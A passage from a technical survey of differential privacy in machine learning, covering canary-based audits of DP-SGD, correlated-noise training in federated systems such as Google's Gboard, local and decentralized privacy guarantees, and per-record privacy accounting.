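Nasr and colleagues then gave the adversary every iterate. The adversary inserted the same kind of crafted record and used either the average or maximum error over all iterates, whichever worked better. The extra access helped only slightly. On Purchase, with a proved ε of 2, the empirical ε was 0.25. They concluded that the finished model leaks almost as much as the whole sequence of iterates.

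The result improved to 0.37 when the adversary could replace the inserted record at each step. The adversary simulates one training step on a candidate record, checks how the step changes the model's error on a separate test record, and adjusts the candidate to make this change larger. The privacy proof allows the inserted record to change between steps, although ordinary records stay the same throughout training.

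In the gradient attack, the adversary inserts a gradient directly instead of a record, as a participant in federated learning could. The adversary watches the first part of training and picks the parameters that move least. The inserted gradient has total length C and pushes half of these parameters up and half down by equal amounts. To detect this watermark, the adversary measures how far each later update moves the parameters in the same pattern, then combines the evidence from all steps. The empirical ε was higher than in the poisoning attacks but only 0.3 for a proved ε of 1, and the gap between the two widened as the proved ε grew.

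In the dataset attack, the adversary also removes interference from other records' gradients. It labels random inputs with the untrained network's predictions, so the network already fits them and their gradients are negligible. It also sets the learning rate to zero, because otherwise the noise would soon change the parameters and those gradients would grow. The parameters then never change, so the adversary has to observe the noisy gradients directly. This training can't produce a useful model, but the guarantee covers every dataset and learning rate. When the proved ε was 4, the empirical ε was 3.6.

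### Why the direction matters

Seeing every iterate helped little, even though the proof depends heavily on publishing them. One reason is that the poisoning adversary reduced each iterate to a single number, the error on one record. Successive iterates differ by only a small step, so their errors on that record are similar, and averaging hundreds of them adds little evidence. The noise in successive updates, however, is independent.

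To use the updates effectively, the adversary has to know the direction of the record's gradient. In a network with a million parameters and σ = 1, the noise in one update has a length of about 1,000C, while the record's gradient has a length of at most C. If the adversary measures only the squared length of the update, the record shifts this value by about 1/1,400 of its standard deviation. If the adversary instead measures the update along the direction of the record's gradient, noise in all other directions no longer affects the measurement, and the record shifts it by a full standard deviation.

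Whether the intermediate iterates help the adversary then depends on how the direction of the canary's gradient changes. In the earlier example with full batches, σ = 10 and 100 steps, assume that the other records contribute nothing along the directions the adversary tests. If the canary's gradient points the same way at every step, the adversary can subtract the final weights from the initial ones and measure the difference along that direction. With a constant learning rate, this gives the sum of all 100 measurements, so μ = 1 even without the intermediate iterates. If the gradient points in a new, perpendicular direction at every step, an adversary with the transcript can still measure each update along the right direction and reach μ = 1. But the difference between the first and last weights combines each contribution with the noise from all 100 steps, so an adversary who has only that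 difference gets μ = 0.1, even knowing all the directions.

A real record is closer to the changing case, because its gradient depends on the current parameters. An adversary who knows the record and sees the iterates can recompute that gradient at each step. The 2021 adversary with a fixed record could have done this but didn't, so its small gain shows that this attack used the iterates poorly, not that publishing them is nearly harmless.

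### The 2023 audit on ordinary datasets

In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) tested every training step for a canary gradient. At each step, the trainer draws two batches, clips and sums the gradients in each, and adds noise to both sums. It then adds the canary gradient to one of the sums. The auditor takes the dot product of each sum with the canary. After rescaling, the results follow N(0, σ²) without the canary and N(1, σ²) with it.

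The canary gradient is zero at every parameter except one, where it equals C. Ordinary gradients are spread over a very large number of parameters and contribute almost nothing to that parameter's gradient, so the dataset no longer has to be artificial.

Each step is now a separate round of the distinguishing game. One run of 2,500 steps gives 5,000 measurements, whereas the 2021 attacks produced only one guess per run. The whole audit takes about as much computation as two training runs.

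The other improvement is statistical. With δ = 10^-5, the outputs that reveal the full ε are so rare that the auditor would need about 100 million observations to count enough of them. Because the noise is Gaussian, the auditor can instead estimate μ from common outputs:

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − FP) − Φ⁻¹(FN),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ and both error rates are again upper confidence limits. About 1,000 observations are then enough. Consider an attack with a false-positive rate of 23% and a true-positive rate of 31%. The older formula gives ε = 0.3. But no attack can do much better at that false-positive rate if μ is about 0.25, which corresponds to ε of about 1 at δ = 10^-5. The attack is nearly perfect, and the older formula makes it look weak.

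An accountant then converts the bound for one step into a bound for the whole run, allowing for random batches. The final figure thus combines a measurement of single steps with a composition theorem. For a wide residual network (a standard image classifier) on CIFAR-10, the results were as follows:

| Proved ε | Older formula | Gaussian formula | Gaussian formula, Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
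| 1 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 3.40 | 3.73 |
| 8 | 3.63 | 5.80 | 7.09 |
| 16 | 5.25 | 11.14 | 13.95 |

The first two columns of estimates use Clopper–Pearson limits. The Bayesian interval starts from a neutral prior over the error rates and usually gives a higher lower bound. Nasr and colleagues obtained similar figures on the Purchase dataset and on images made of random pixels with random labels. The model with ε = 8 reached 79% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the training settings were realistic. Nasr and colleagues report that the 2021 method found an ε below 1 on ordinary CIFAR-10 data when the proved value was 8.

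Auditors often use the same observations to choose the threshold between "in" and "out" and to compute the bound. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that this is technically invalid, since picking the best of many thresholds favors those that did well by chance. It matters little for their gradient canary, because every threshold gives the same μ when the two distributions are Gaussian with equal width and there are enough observations.

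The problem is more serious in other settings. In Modi and colleagues' own audits, where the adversary saw only the final model, the estimates often fell to between a third and a tenth of their former size when the threshold was chosen on separate models. They also show that the Gaussian formula can fail to describe an algorithm that uses random batches or hides its intermediate steps. Suppose a record takes part with probability ½ and shifts a measurement by one standard deviation if it does. The measurement then follows a mixture of two normal distributions, and no single μ reproduces the resulting error rates.

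### Gradient canaries and input canaries

A gradient canary lets the adversary insert a gradient directly, which few attackers can do. In most settings, a person contributes a record, and the model determines its gradient. Nasr and colleagues therefore repeated the 2023 audit with input canaries. In this version, the adversary sees every update but can insert only records.

This adversary crafts a new record at each training step. It cannot see the clean gradients of the training data, so it estimates their average direction from other data of the same kind. It then alters a record until its gradient is nearly perpendicular to that average, and measures how far the noisy gradient sum points along the record's gradient. Records crafted this way worked better than blank images, mislabelled images or standard adversarial examples.

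The estimates were close to the proved ε for the wide residual network when ε was below 10, but far below it for a smaller convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Gradient canaries had worked about equally well on both. The leakage that an adversary limited to records can demonstrate therefore depends on the architecture.

The result also depends on the stage of training. The audit with input canaries used only the first 250 of 2,500 steps, because these gave a higher estimate than the full run. The reported ε therefore assumes that every step leaks as much as the early ones, and overstates the leakage the attack measured over the whole run. Nasr and colleagues do not settle the cause. The adversary may find it harder to craft records with long gradients once the network has learned its task, whereas a gradient canary has length C at every step by construction. The estimates on the random images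 did not decline this way.

When the adversary had to insert a fixed record before training and could only query the finished model, the estimated ε on CIFAR-10 fell to about 1.6, compared with a proved ε of 8.

The gradient canary's artificial strength is an advantage for checking software. Nasr and colleagues planted errors in an implementation with a claimed ε of 1.27. In one test they added too little noise, so the true ε was 1.57. Their audit detected this, while older methods missed the same kind of error even at a true ε of 2.17. In another test they clipped the gradients after averaging. Every method detected a violation, but the Gaussian formula estimated ε at more than 35, while the older estimates stayed below 10 and could suggest that some privacy remained.

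Such an audit can still miss errors. In most of these tests the canary joined every step, so the audit would probably not detect a fault in how the software draws its random batches. Annamalai and colleagues add that inserting canaries this way requires large changes to the training code. The auditor therefore tests a modified version of the software and may miss some bugs in the original.

### Auditing in a single run

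Two training runs still take a lot of compute for a large model. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (2025) applies the 2023 procedure during training and updates the bound as observations arrive. It can find a violation in less than one full run, but its estimate covers only a single step and does not account for composition or random batches.

Another approach uses many canaries in one run and tests which were included in training. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) notes that this takes far less compute than repeated training but can give looser bounds. One reason is that earlier one-run audits turned each canary's score into a guess of "in" or "out" and discarded the strength of the evidence.

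Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, keep the scores. They project every noisy update onto each canary's gradient and add up the results over T steps, dividing by √T. Each canary has length C and takes part in a step with probability q. In units of C, its score then approximately follows

- N(0, σ²) if the canary is absent from the dataset,
- N(q√T, σ² + q(1 − q)) if it is present.

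The second number in brackets is the variance. The auditor estimates the mean and variance of each group, then reports the smallest ε implied by any values within a 95% confidence region.

Agrawal and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 steps, using 5,000 canaries and a batch size of 4,096. When the proved ε was 8, their audit estimated ε at 6.65, while two earlier one-run methods gave 4.70 and 3.33 in the same setting. Across the values of ε they tried, the new audit's estimates were between 63% and 84% of the proved value. The canaries lowered the model's accuracy by about one percentage point.

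Their formula also explains part of the remaining gap. With q = 0.0819 and σ = 2.6245, the average scores are about 1.56 standard deviations apart, which gives ε of about 7.5 at δ = 10^-5. This audit would not reach 8 even with unlimited canaries, partly because summing discards information about which steps seem to have included the canary. The rest of the gap, from 7.5 to 6.65, comes from estimating the distributions with a limited number of canaries.

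The method assumes that each canary's gradient always has length C and that ordinary records contribute nothing along its direction. A gradient canary on a single parameter guarantees only the first assumption. To check the second, Agrawal and colleagues compared the scores of absent canaries with the distribution that noise alone would produce. They found no visible difference outside the extreme tails, where there were few observations. The audit's 95% confidence depends on both assumptions holding.

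Unlike most of the 2023 tests, this audit includes random batches, so it can detect sampling errors. When the software sampled records at twice the rate it accounted for, the true ε rose from the claimed 8 to 18.88, and the audit gave 16.16. When training ran for twice the planned number of steps, the true ε was 12.12. The audit gave 9.78, which exposed the error, while both older methods gave values below 8.

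### Tight bounds and ordinary records

An audit is tight if its lower bound on ε is close to the proved upper bound. A better proof then can't reduce ε by much for an adversary with the same powers. Nasr and colleagues concluded in 2021 that better accounting alone would no longer lower ε for DP-SGD, and that further progress would require changing the algorithm or restricting the adversary.

The later audits narrow down which restrictions on the adversary could improve the privacy guarantee. In 2021 it seemed possible that the varying gradients of ordinary records would hide a canary and allow a better guarantee on realistic data. The 2023 results rule out any large improvement of this kind if the adversary sees the updates and can insert gradients. Letting the adversary insert only records, not gradients, may help for some networks, but not for the wide residual network at ε below 10. Hiding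 the iterates might also help.

A tight audit measures how much the canary leaks, and a typical record may leak much less. The canary's gradient reaches the clipping norm at every step and points in a direction in which other records' gradients have almost no component. In the setting of Agrawal and colleagues, a record whose gradient had length C/10 throughout training would have its score shifted by about 0.16 standard deviations, compared with 1.56 for the canary. Even if no other record contributed along its direction, this shift would correspond to an ε of about 0.55, compared with 7.5 for the canary.

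Audit results also vary among ordinary records. Modi and colleagues audited a digit classifier on images in which colour split each class into a 75% majority and a 25% minority. With access only to the final model, they obtained ε = 1.145 for a minority canary and 0.043 for a majority canary.

However, low audit results can't replace the proof. On ordinary CIFAR-10 data with a proved ε of 8, the audit estimate rose from below 1 to about 7 within two years because auditors found a better test for the same algorithm, DP-SGD. Someone who had reduced the noise based on the 2021 estimate would have exposed records to an attack that nobody had yet tried.

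In a second example, Modi and colleagues add a filter to DP-SGD that regularly drops the records with the largest gradients in each class, and prove that the privacy guarantee stays the same. In audits with input canaries and a final-model adversary, the filter brought the empirical ε close to zero in many tests. They then inserted 500 identical gradient canaries, each just small enough to escape the filter. Auditing these canaries as a group gave an ε of about 27 both with and without the filter.

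## Federated learning, where other parties see the updates

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model by exchanging models and updates rather than raw data, so parties other than the trainer receive at least some of the transcript. The server therefore has the white-box adversary's view of training, and each participant has some of that view. The assumption of such an adversary can look overly cautious when one company trains a model on its own machines.

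### One round of training

At the start of each round, the server picks a group of available devices and sends them the current model. Each device trains the model on its own data for a few steps, clips the resulting change in the parameters to a maximum length of C, and sends it back. The server adds up these changes, updates the model and begins the next round. Either the devices or the server adds noise. Because each device clips its whole contribution, the natural unit of privacy is all of one user's data rather than a single record.

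Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but not the individual ones. It changes only the server's view:

| Party | Without secure aggregation | With secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Each device's update and every iterate | The sum of the updates and every iterate |
| Participating device | Its own update, and the iterate in each round it joins | The same |
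| Outsider | The final model and any published checkpoints | The same |

If the server adds the noise, it sees the exact updates or their exact sum first. The guarantee then protects users only from people who receive the models. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe an older Google system that combined secure aggregation with noise from the devices, so that the sum was already noisy when it reached the server. (Secure aggregation without any noise gives no worst-case guarantee, because an adversary might know all the other updates.)

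A proof for the hidden-state setting would not apply to this protocol. The server holds every iterate and has to send it to thousands of devices, so an adversary who controls a few of them can collect many of the iterates. The same problem arises when a developer trains a model privately on its own machines but publishes checkpoints during training, since anyone can then compare successive versions.

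Federated training also makes it hard to get the privacy benefit of random batches. Phones typically take part only when they are idle, charging and on Wi-Fi, so the server can't draw a uniform random sample. In a 38-day run for a Japanese keyboard model, Daly and colleagues found that only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available devices contributed. Devices were more likely to be selected if they were available more often, or at times when few others were. The server also knows which devices it selected.

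### Noise that cancels across rounds

DP-SGD needs much more noise without the benefit of random batches. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative that removes part of the earlier noise in later rounds. Practitioners call it DP-FTRL, after the older "follow the regularized leader" family of algorithms.

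In a simple version, the server draws fresh noise z_t with standard deviation σC in round t and adds z_t − λz_{t−1} to the sum of updates. If λ = ½, the total noise in the model after four rounds is ½z_1 + ½z_2 + ½z_3 + z_4, which has standard deviation 1.32σC. Independent noise would give 2σC.

This cancellation weakens privacy, because an adversary who sees every update can use it too. The adversary can add half of the previous update to the current one, a quarter of the one before that, and so on, which removes all the old noise and leaves z_t as the only noise. The same calculation brings back the old gradients, so a device that took part only in round 1 appears in four measurements, with weights 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛, each with fresh noise.

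Sensitivity must therefore cover the whole sequence. Let row t of a matrix G hold the sum of the clipped updates in round t, and let W be the matrix of weights. In the example,

W =
| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Measurement 2 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Measurement 3 | ¼ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Measurement 4 | ⅛ | ¼ | ½ | 1 |

The adversary's view is equivalent to WG plus independent noise. (The term "matrix factorisation" refers to the choice of W, which is one of two factors of the matrix that computes running sums.) Let π be the set of rounds that a device joins. If no entry of WᵀW is negative, the sensitivity of WG is sC, where

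s² = max over permitted π of Σ_{t,u ∈ π} (WᵀW)[t,u],

and the whole run has μ = s/σ. Here neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one device's data with a placeholder whose updates are zero. The terms with t = u count each participation separately, while the others account for the overlap between the traces of different participations. With independent noise there is no overlap, so k participations give s = √k. If every device joins all T rounds, this is the earlier result μ = √T/σ.

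Suppose a device may join two of the four rounds, at least two rounds apart. The worst choice is rounds 1 and 3. Their columns have squared lengths of 1.33 and 1.25 and a dot product of 0.31, so s² = 1.33 + 1.25 + 2 × 0.31 = 3.20 and s = 1.79. The table compares the noise in the four-round total when the trainer sets σ to give μ = 1:

| Permitted participation | s, correlated noise | s, independent noise | Total noise, correlated | Total noise, independent |
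|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 1.15 | 1.00 | 1.52C | 2.00C |
| Two rounds, at least two apart | 1.79 | 1.41 | 2.37C | 2.83C |
| Every round | 3.13 | 2.00 | 4.15C | 4.00C |

The advantage disappears when a device may join every round. Pillutla and colleagues prove that independent noise is then best for minimising the largest error in any running total. They note that without participation limits, computing s for a general matrix is NP-hard. Deployed systems therefore limit both the number of participations and the minimum gap between them. A phone can enforce the gap itself by recording when it last took part.

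Correlated noise helps more as training gets longer. If each device joins only one of n rounds, the squared error in the total grows in proportion to n with independent noise. Setting λ = 1 − 1/√n reduces the growth to √n, and more elaborate matrices reduce it further. On CIFAR-10, with a small network and batches of 500, correlated noise matched or beat ordinary DP-SGD once ε reached about 3, even though only DP-SGD benefited from random batches.

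### When later gradients depend on earlier outputs

The sensitivity formula treats the gradients as fixed, but in training they depend on earlier outputs. Step-by-step composition handles this dependence when each round's noise is independent. With correlated noise, the rounds share randomness, so they can't be treated as separate releases.

A theorem by Pillutla and colleagues solves the problem for Gaussian noise. If changing one device's data changes WG by at most sC for every fixed sequence of iterates, then the run has μ = s/σ, no matter how each iterate depends on the earlier outputs. The guarantee covers the full sequence of noisy updates and iterates.

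The other devices' updates cancel once the earlier outputs are fixed, as in the argument for one step of DP-SGD. Only the target device's contribution remains, and its total over the run stays within sC on every path. Pillutla and colleagues warn that the corresponding statement is false for some other kinds of noise.

### Google's keyboard models

Google uses DP-FTRL to train the language models behind Gboard, its Android keyboard. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), the first production model with a formal guarantee was a Spanish next-word predictor released in February 2022. Its user-level guarantee was ρ = 0.81 under zero-concentrated differential privacy, a variant of differential privacy. For Gaussian noise, ρ = μ²/2, so this model had μ = 1.27.

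Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, report more than twenty further models with ρ between 0.2 and 2, or μ between about 0.6 and 2. They used secure aggregation for only two of them. For the others, the server could receive individual updates, so ρ limits what recipients of the models can learn but not what the server can learn.

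In the newest results, from September 2026, Daly and colleagues compared an English model from a new training system with the existing production model, using 3.5 million devices for each. Typing speed and the rate at which users corrected suggestions stayed about the same, while ρ fell from 0.641 to 0.215. This threefold drop overstates the improvement, because ρ grows with the square of μ, which fell from 1.13 to 0.66. Training at this scale can involve more than ten million devices, so δ should be well below 10^-7. At δ = 10^-8, ε is about 6.6 for the production model and 3.6 for the new one.

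Much of the improvement comes from controlling participation. In the old system, a phone could take part once every 144 hours. Over 5,000 rounds of one English run, this allowed up to eight participations, at least 561 rounds apart. In the new system, phones upload encrypted training data once and the server decides when to use it. A phone's data then enters at most three rounds, at least 1,822 apart. For ρ = 0.232, the required noise multiplier drops from 9.54 to 5.16. The formula μ = s/σ implies that s, the most one device can change the weighted sequence in units of C, falls from about 6.5 to 3.5.

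The server processes the uploads inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a computer designed to keep their contents from the operator. The operator can read only what the published training code releases. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that runs for 1,000 rounds and releases a checkpoint every ten. The iterates in between stay hidden, but the DP-FTRL guarantee does not rely on hiding them. If the program crashes in round 206, it may resume from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205. It may not resume from an earlier state, because it could then release an old checkpoint again with different noise, and an adversary could combine the copies to learn more.

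The operator can still see which encrypted uploads each round uses, so random batches do not improve the privacy accounting. Daly and colleagues suggest shuffling the uploads or requesting more of them than the program needs, which could lower ρ without adding noise. The protection against the operator also depends on the hardware, which has known security weaknesses.

### Noise added separately on each device

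Users who trust neither a server nor its hardware can randomise their own updates before sending them. Local differential privacy requires each device's message to be nearly as likely under any one input as under any other. This makes the result much less accurate. If each of the 6,500 devices in a Gboard round adds as much noise as would be needed to protect their sum, the total noise is √6,500, or about 80, times larger than if the noise were added once to the sum.

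Matsumoto, Liew and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Lower Bounds of Local Differential Privacy via Adversary Instantiations*, audited one such method. The device clips its gradient and sends only a random direction. For a gradient at the clipping norm, this direction is on the gradient's side with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 98.2% at ε = 4. An adversary who must tell such a gradient from its exact opposite can check which side the direction falls on, and this test reaches the theoretical limit.

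Matsumoto and colleagues tested six adversaries with 10,000 trials per measurement. On MNIST with ε = 4, an adversary who saw the randomised message and compared two ordinary images measured an empirical ε of only 0.94. Altering an image to increase the model's error on it didn't help. Flipping the gradient raised the result to 3.99. When the server also sent out a malicious model designed to produce a long gradient, the result was 4.07, slightly above the proved value. This doesn't show a violation, because they averaged point estimates instead of using confidence limits.

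Adversaries who saw only the updated model generally did much worse. With ordinary images, one test gave 0.12 with a single client and 0.06 with ten. Matsumoto and colleagues suggest that a secure aggregator could therefore justify a larger ε. The single-client results give little support for this. The adversary had the model from before and after an update based on one randomised gradient, and subtracting the two would normally recover that gradient's direction, but most of the attacks compared only the model's errors on the images. A real aggregator hides each client's message better by combining it with many others, but the audit doesn't establish how much better.

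### Fixing the messages in a network without a server

In some networks, participants, called agents, train without a server by exchanging information directly with their neighbours. Chen, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Differentially Private Gradient-Tracking-Based Distributed Stochastic Optimization over Directed Graphs*, distinguish two adversaries: an agent that follows the protocol but tries to learn about the others, and an eavesdropper who reads every channel. They also point out that many earlier privacy results gave a budget only for each iteration, which doesn't limit the total leakage over a long run.

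*Communication-Efficient Differentially Private Gradient Tracking for Distributed Optimization via Local Updates* (Maithripala, Qiu and Lin, 2026) bounds the total privacy loss to an eavesdropper who watches forever. Each agent stores a state x, its current estimate of the solution, and a tracker y, which follows the average gradient across the network. The agents alternate between a local step and a step in which they send x and y to their neighbours. Even though the agents send messages only half the time, an observer who knows the step size α and the averaging weights can reconstruct every gradient if the messages contain no noise. The first gradient is particularly easy to recover, because the state starts at zero and the first local step changes it by −α times that gradient.

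The private version adds Laplace noise to both messages. Its privacy is harder to prove than DP-SGD's because the messages don't determine the agents' internal states. Each agent uses its own exact tracker in the next step, so a change in its data can persist in memory that the adversary never sees.

Maithripala and colleagues deal with this by fixing a common transcript. They suppose the adversary saw the same messages under both datasets and ask how far the internal states could differ. The agents whose data did not change also received the same messages, so their states are identical. For the remaining agent, let Δx_k and Δy_k be the differences in its state and tracker at communication step k, and let h_k be the difference between the values of its original gradient function at the two states. If gradients change by at most L times the distance between states, then h_k has length at most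 L‖Δx_k‖.

In the communication step, the averages of the messages cancel because the transcript is the same. This leaves

Δx_{k+1} = −αΔy_k, Δy_{k+1} = h_{k+1} − h_k.

The following local step gives

Δx_{k+2} = −αΔy_k − α(h_{k+1} − h_k), Δy_{k+2} = h_{k+2} − h_k.

Bounding the lengths of these vectors yields a recursion from one communication step to the next:

‖Δx_{k+2}‖ ≤ αL‖Δx_k‖ + α(1 + αL)‖Δy_k‖,

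‖Δy_{k+2}‖ ≤ L(1 + αL)‖Δx_k‖ + αL(1 + αL)‖Δy_k‖.

Suppose the data change shifts the agent's gradient by a vector of length at most r. At the first communication step, the bounds are αr for the state and (1 + αL)r for the tracker. With L = 1 and α = 0.1, they develop as follows, in units of r:

| Communication step | State difference | Tracker difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.100 | 1.100 |
| 2nd | 0.131 | 0.231 |
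| 3rd | 0.039 | 0.170 |
| 4th | 0.023 | 0.061 |

Each communication step adds to the privacy loss at most the sum of these differences divided by the current noise scales. The noise also shrinks over time so that the agents can settle on a solution. If its scale falls to 0.81 times its previous value at each communication step, it shrinks more slowly than the differences, which eventually fall to about 0.45 times theirs, so the total privacy loss is finite. For a model with one parameter, starting both noise scales at 2.33r gives ε = 1 for the entire infinite transcript.

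However, the guarantee covers only changes that shift the agent's gradient by the same vector at every parameter value. In the earlier one-parameter example, the gradient is x²θ − xy, where x is now the input and y the label. Changing the label shifts the gradient by a constant, so the guarantee applies if the shift is small enough. Removing the record also removes the term x²θ, which varies with θ, so the proof doesn't cover removal.

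### When each party sees only part of the transcript

A user who can't eavesdrop sees far less than the full transcript. Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Privacy–Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy*, analyse a network in which users pass one model around. Whoever holds the model takes a few noisy training steps and sends it to a randomly chosen neighbour. They give a separate guarantee for each pair of users, which limits what user j can learn about user i from the models that reach j.

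They start with the number of hops the model takes to first reach j after i has used it, and calculate the probability of each possible number. If the model never reaches j during training, j learns nothing about i from the model. For convex problems, they also account for the noise that other users add along the way, but they don't do this for neural networks.

The model may reach j several times, so the guarantee composes this loss over the visits. In a network of n users, j receives the model about T/n times in T rounds. With 256 users and 2,560 rounds, that is about ten visits. The actual number varies, so there is a small probability that j receives the model unusually often and the guarantee fails.

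Li and colleagues compare their accounting with an earlier method by calculating how much noise each needs for the same privacy guarantee. Theirs needs less, which on MNIST with ε = 5 raises accuracy from 81.3% to 86.9% when every user can reach every other directly, and from 64.7% to 79.2% on a sparser network. These gains come from better accounting for the same kind of random walk, but they depend on user j seeing only its own part of the transcript. Several users who pool their messages can see more, and an eavesdropper on all channels sees the whole transcript.

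For groups that collude, Li and colleagues study a second algorithm, in which users train in parallel and every pair of neighbours shares a secret source of noise. One neighbour adds this noise to its update and the other subtracts it, so the noise hides each update but cancels in the total. Each user also adds independent noise, which remains. Let a be the standard deviation of the independent noise, b that of the shared noise, and m the number of users outside the colluding group. For one round, their bound is

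μ = C · √(1/(ma²) + (1 − 1/m)/(a² + κb²)),

where κ is larger for better-connected networks. Without shared noise, μ is C/a, as it would be if each user relied on its own noise alone. With a great deal of shared noise, it approaches C/(a√m), close to what a trusted server could achieve by publishing only the noisy total. In a connected network of sixteen users with no colluders, that is a quarter of C/a. If seven of them collude, the limit rises to a third, because the colluders can subtract their own noise and every secret they share with the other nine.

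## Separate privacy accounts for each record

At every step, DP-SGD adds enough noise for every record to have a gradient of length C, although many records have much shorter gradients for most of training. Ertan and van Dijk describe this noise as one of the main reasons private training loses accuracy. A trainer may therefore be tempted to reduce the noise as the gradients shrink.

### Noise scaled to the observed gradients

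Suppose the trainer uses full batches, measures the longest gradient at each step, and sets the standard deviation of the noise to σ times that length instead of σC. The standard deviation then depends on the data, and a white-box adversary can estimate it. The adversary subtracts the other records' gradients from the update, which leaves mostly noise. If the network has a million parameters, this gives a million samples of the noise, enough to estimate its standard deviation to within about 1/√(2 × 10^6), or 0.07%.

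If the longest gradient among the other records is 0.50C and the extra record's is 0.51C, the noise is 2% larger when the record is present. That is a difference of about 28 standard errors, so a single update reveals whether the record is present. Raising σ doesn't help, because it multiplies both noise levels by the same factor. Scaling the noise to the average length instead leaks less, but still too much. Among 1,000 records, one whose gradient is twice the average length raises the noise by 0.1%, or 1.4 standard errors per update. The noise is also no longer large enough to cover the longest gradient.

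A trainer can still use the data to choose C if the choice is itself private. For some datasets, *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yu, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) sets C to the median gradient length at the start of training. On a set of face photographs, the median was 15.73, and a private estimate with ε = 0.1 was 15.82.

For published statistics, Nissim and colleagues solved the problem with smooth sensitivity. For a dataset D it is

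S(D) = max over all datasets D′ of LS(D′) · e^(−βk),

where LS(D′) is the local sensitivity at D′ and k is the number of records in which D and D′ differ. Changing one record changes S by a factor of at most e^β, so if β is small enough, the noise level reveals little.

If 1,001 incomes can range from zero to one million and all of them are zero, 500 would have to change before one further change could move the median to one million. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10^-5, β is about 0.02 and the smooth sensitivity is about 36, compared with a global sensitivity of one million. With eleven incomes, only five would have to change first, and the smooth sensitivity is about 900,000.

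The method has several drawbacks. Guarantees with δ = 0 require heavy-tailed noise, which occasionally produces very large errors. For some functions, computing S is NP-hard. *Near Instance-Optimality in Differential Privacy* (2020) points out that one nearby dataset with high local sensitivity is enough to force large noise. In high dimensions, β must be tiny because the adversary can measure the noise level very precisely. For Gaussian noise in d dimensions, Nissim and colleagues use β = ε/(4(d + ln(2/δ))). With a million parameters and ε = 0.5, a sensitive dataset would have to be eight million changes away before its influence on S fell by a factor of e.

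Smooth sensitivity can't reduce the noise in DP-SGD if some possible record has a gradient of length C. Every dataset then has a neighbour that contains such a record, so the local sensitivity of the gradient sum is always at least C. Short gradients in the actual dataset limit the privacy loss of the records already there, though not the gradient of a record that someone might add. A trainer can track these losses without changing the noise.

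### Budgets that run out at different times

Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, keep a running total for each record. They measure privacy loss by the Rényi divergence of order α between two distributions P and Q with densities p and q:

R_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · log E_Q[(p/q)^α].

Record i's Rényi privacy loss at order α is the logarithm used by the moments accountant at λ = α − 1, divided by λ. For one full-batch step, this loss is α‖clip(g_i)‖²/(2σ²C²), so a gradient a tenth as long as the clipping threshold C gives a hundredth of the maximum loss.

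These losses are hard to add because each gradient depends on earlier noisy updates, which makes its length random. The standard composition rule requires losses fixed in advance, so it uses the largest possible loss at every step. Feldman and Zrnic prove that the actual losses can be added instead, provided their total never exceeds a budget B on any possible training path. The whole transcript then has a Rényi divergence of at most B.

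The proof uses the ratio of a transcript's probability density under D to its density under D′, where the transcript is drawn from training on D′. This ratio is raised to the power α and multiplied by exp(−(α − 1) × total loss so far). Each new step multiplies the product by a factor whose expected value, given the past, is at most 1, so the product's expected value starts at 1 and never rises. Since the total loss stays within B, the expected value of the ratio to the power α is at most e^((α−1)B), which is the required bound. The argument still holds if the trainer adjusts the noise during training or decides when to stop based on earlier outputs.

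A filter removes each record from training once its budget runs out. Suppose σ = 10 and every record has the budget of 100 worst-case steps (ε of about 5.3 at δ = 10^-5). A record whose gradient always has length C is removed after 100 steps, but one whose gradient always has length C/2 can take part in 400. Training can continue as long as enough records remain.

Removing records could leak information, much as data-dependent noise does. The filter avoids this because a record's total depends only on its own data and on outputs that the adversary has already seen. Given those outputs, adding or removing Alice's record can't change whether Bob's is still active. If Bob's account depended on the rest of the dataset, Alice's record could change whether Bob's was active, and so affect the updates even after her own had dropped out. Feldman and Zrnic therefore define a record's loss as the maximum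 over all datasets that contain it.

They tested the filter on MNIST with full batches. In the last two columns below, C was 1.5 to 2 times its best value.

| ε | Best C, no filter | Best C, filter | Large C, no filter | Large C, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 93.29% | 93.64% | 84.47% | 92.25% |
| 0.5 | 94.62% | 94.90% | 92.07% | 94.30% |
| 1.0 | 96.25% | 96.25% | 94.45% | 95.33% |

The filter adds little when C is well chosen, because the records with budget left are mostly ones the model already classifies correctly, and the difficult records have none left. The gain is larger where C is hard to tune, as in federated learning, where each device can run its own filter. With random batches, however, the filter requires computing every record's gradient at every step, which removes the computational advantage of small batches. *S-BDT* (2023) applies the same filter to boosted decision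 trees, which combine many small trees into one model.

Privacy filters track each record's privacy loss separately but still give everyone the same worst-case guarantee. A record that has used a tenth of its budget can take part in more steps, but its owner's guaranteed ε is no smaller.

### Individual ε along one training run

Yu and colleagues instead run ordinary DP-SGD and report a separate ε for each record. They measure each record's gradient during the actual training run, calculate the privacy loss at each step (allowing for random batches), and convert the total into an ε. To save time, they update the gradient lengths only about three times per epoch. In their tests, the resulting estimates correlated with the exact values at more than 0.99.

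They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and a smaller network on MNIST, with the following results at δ = 10^-5:

| Individual ε | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
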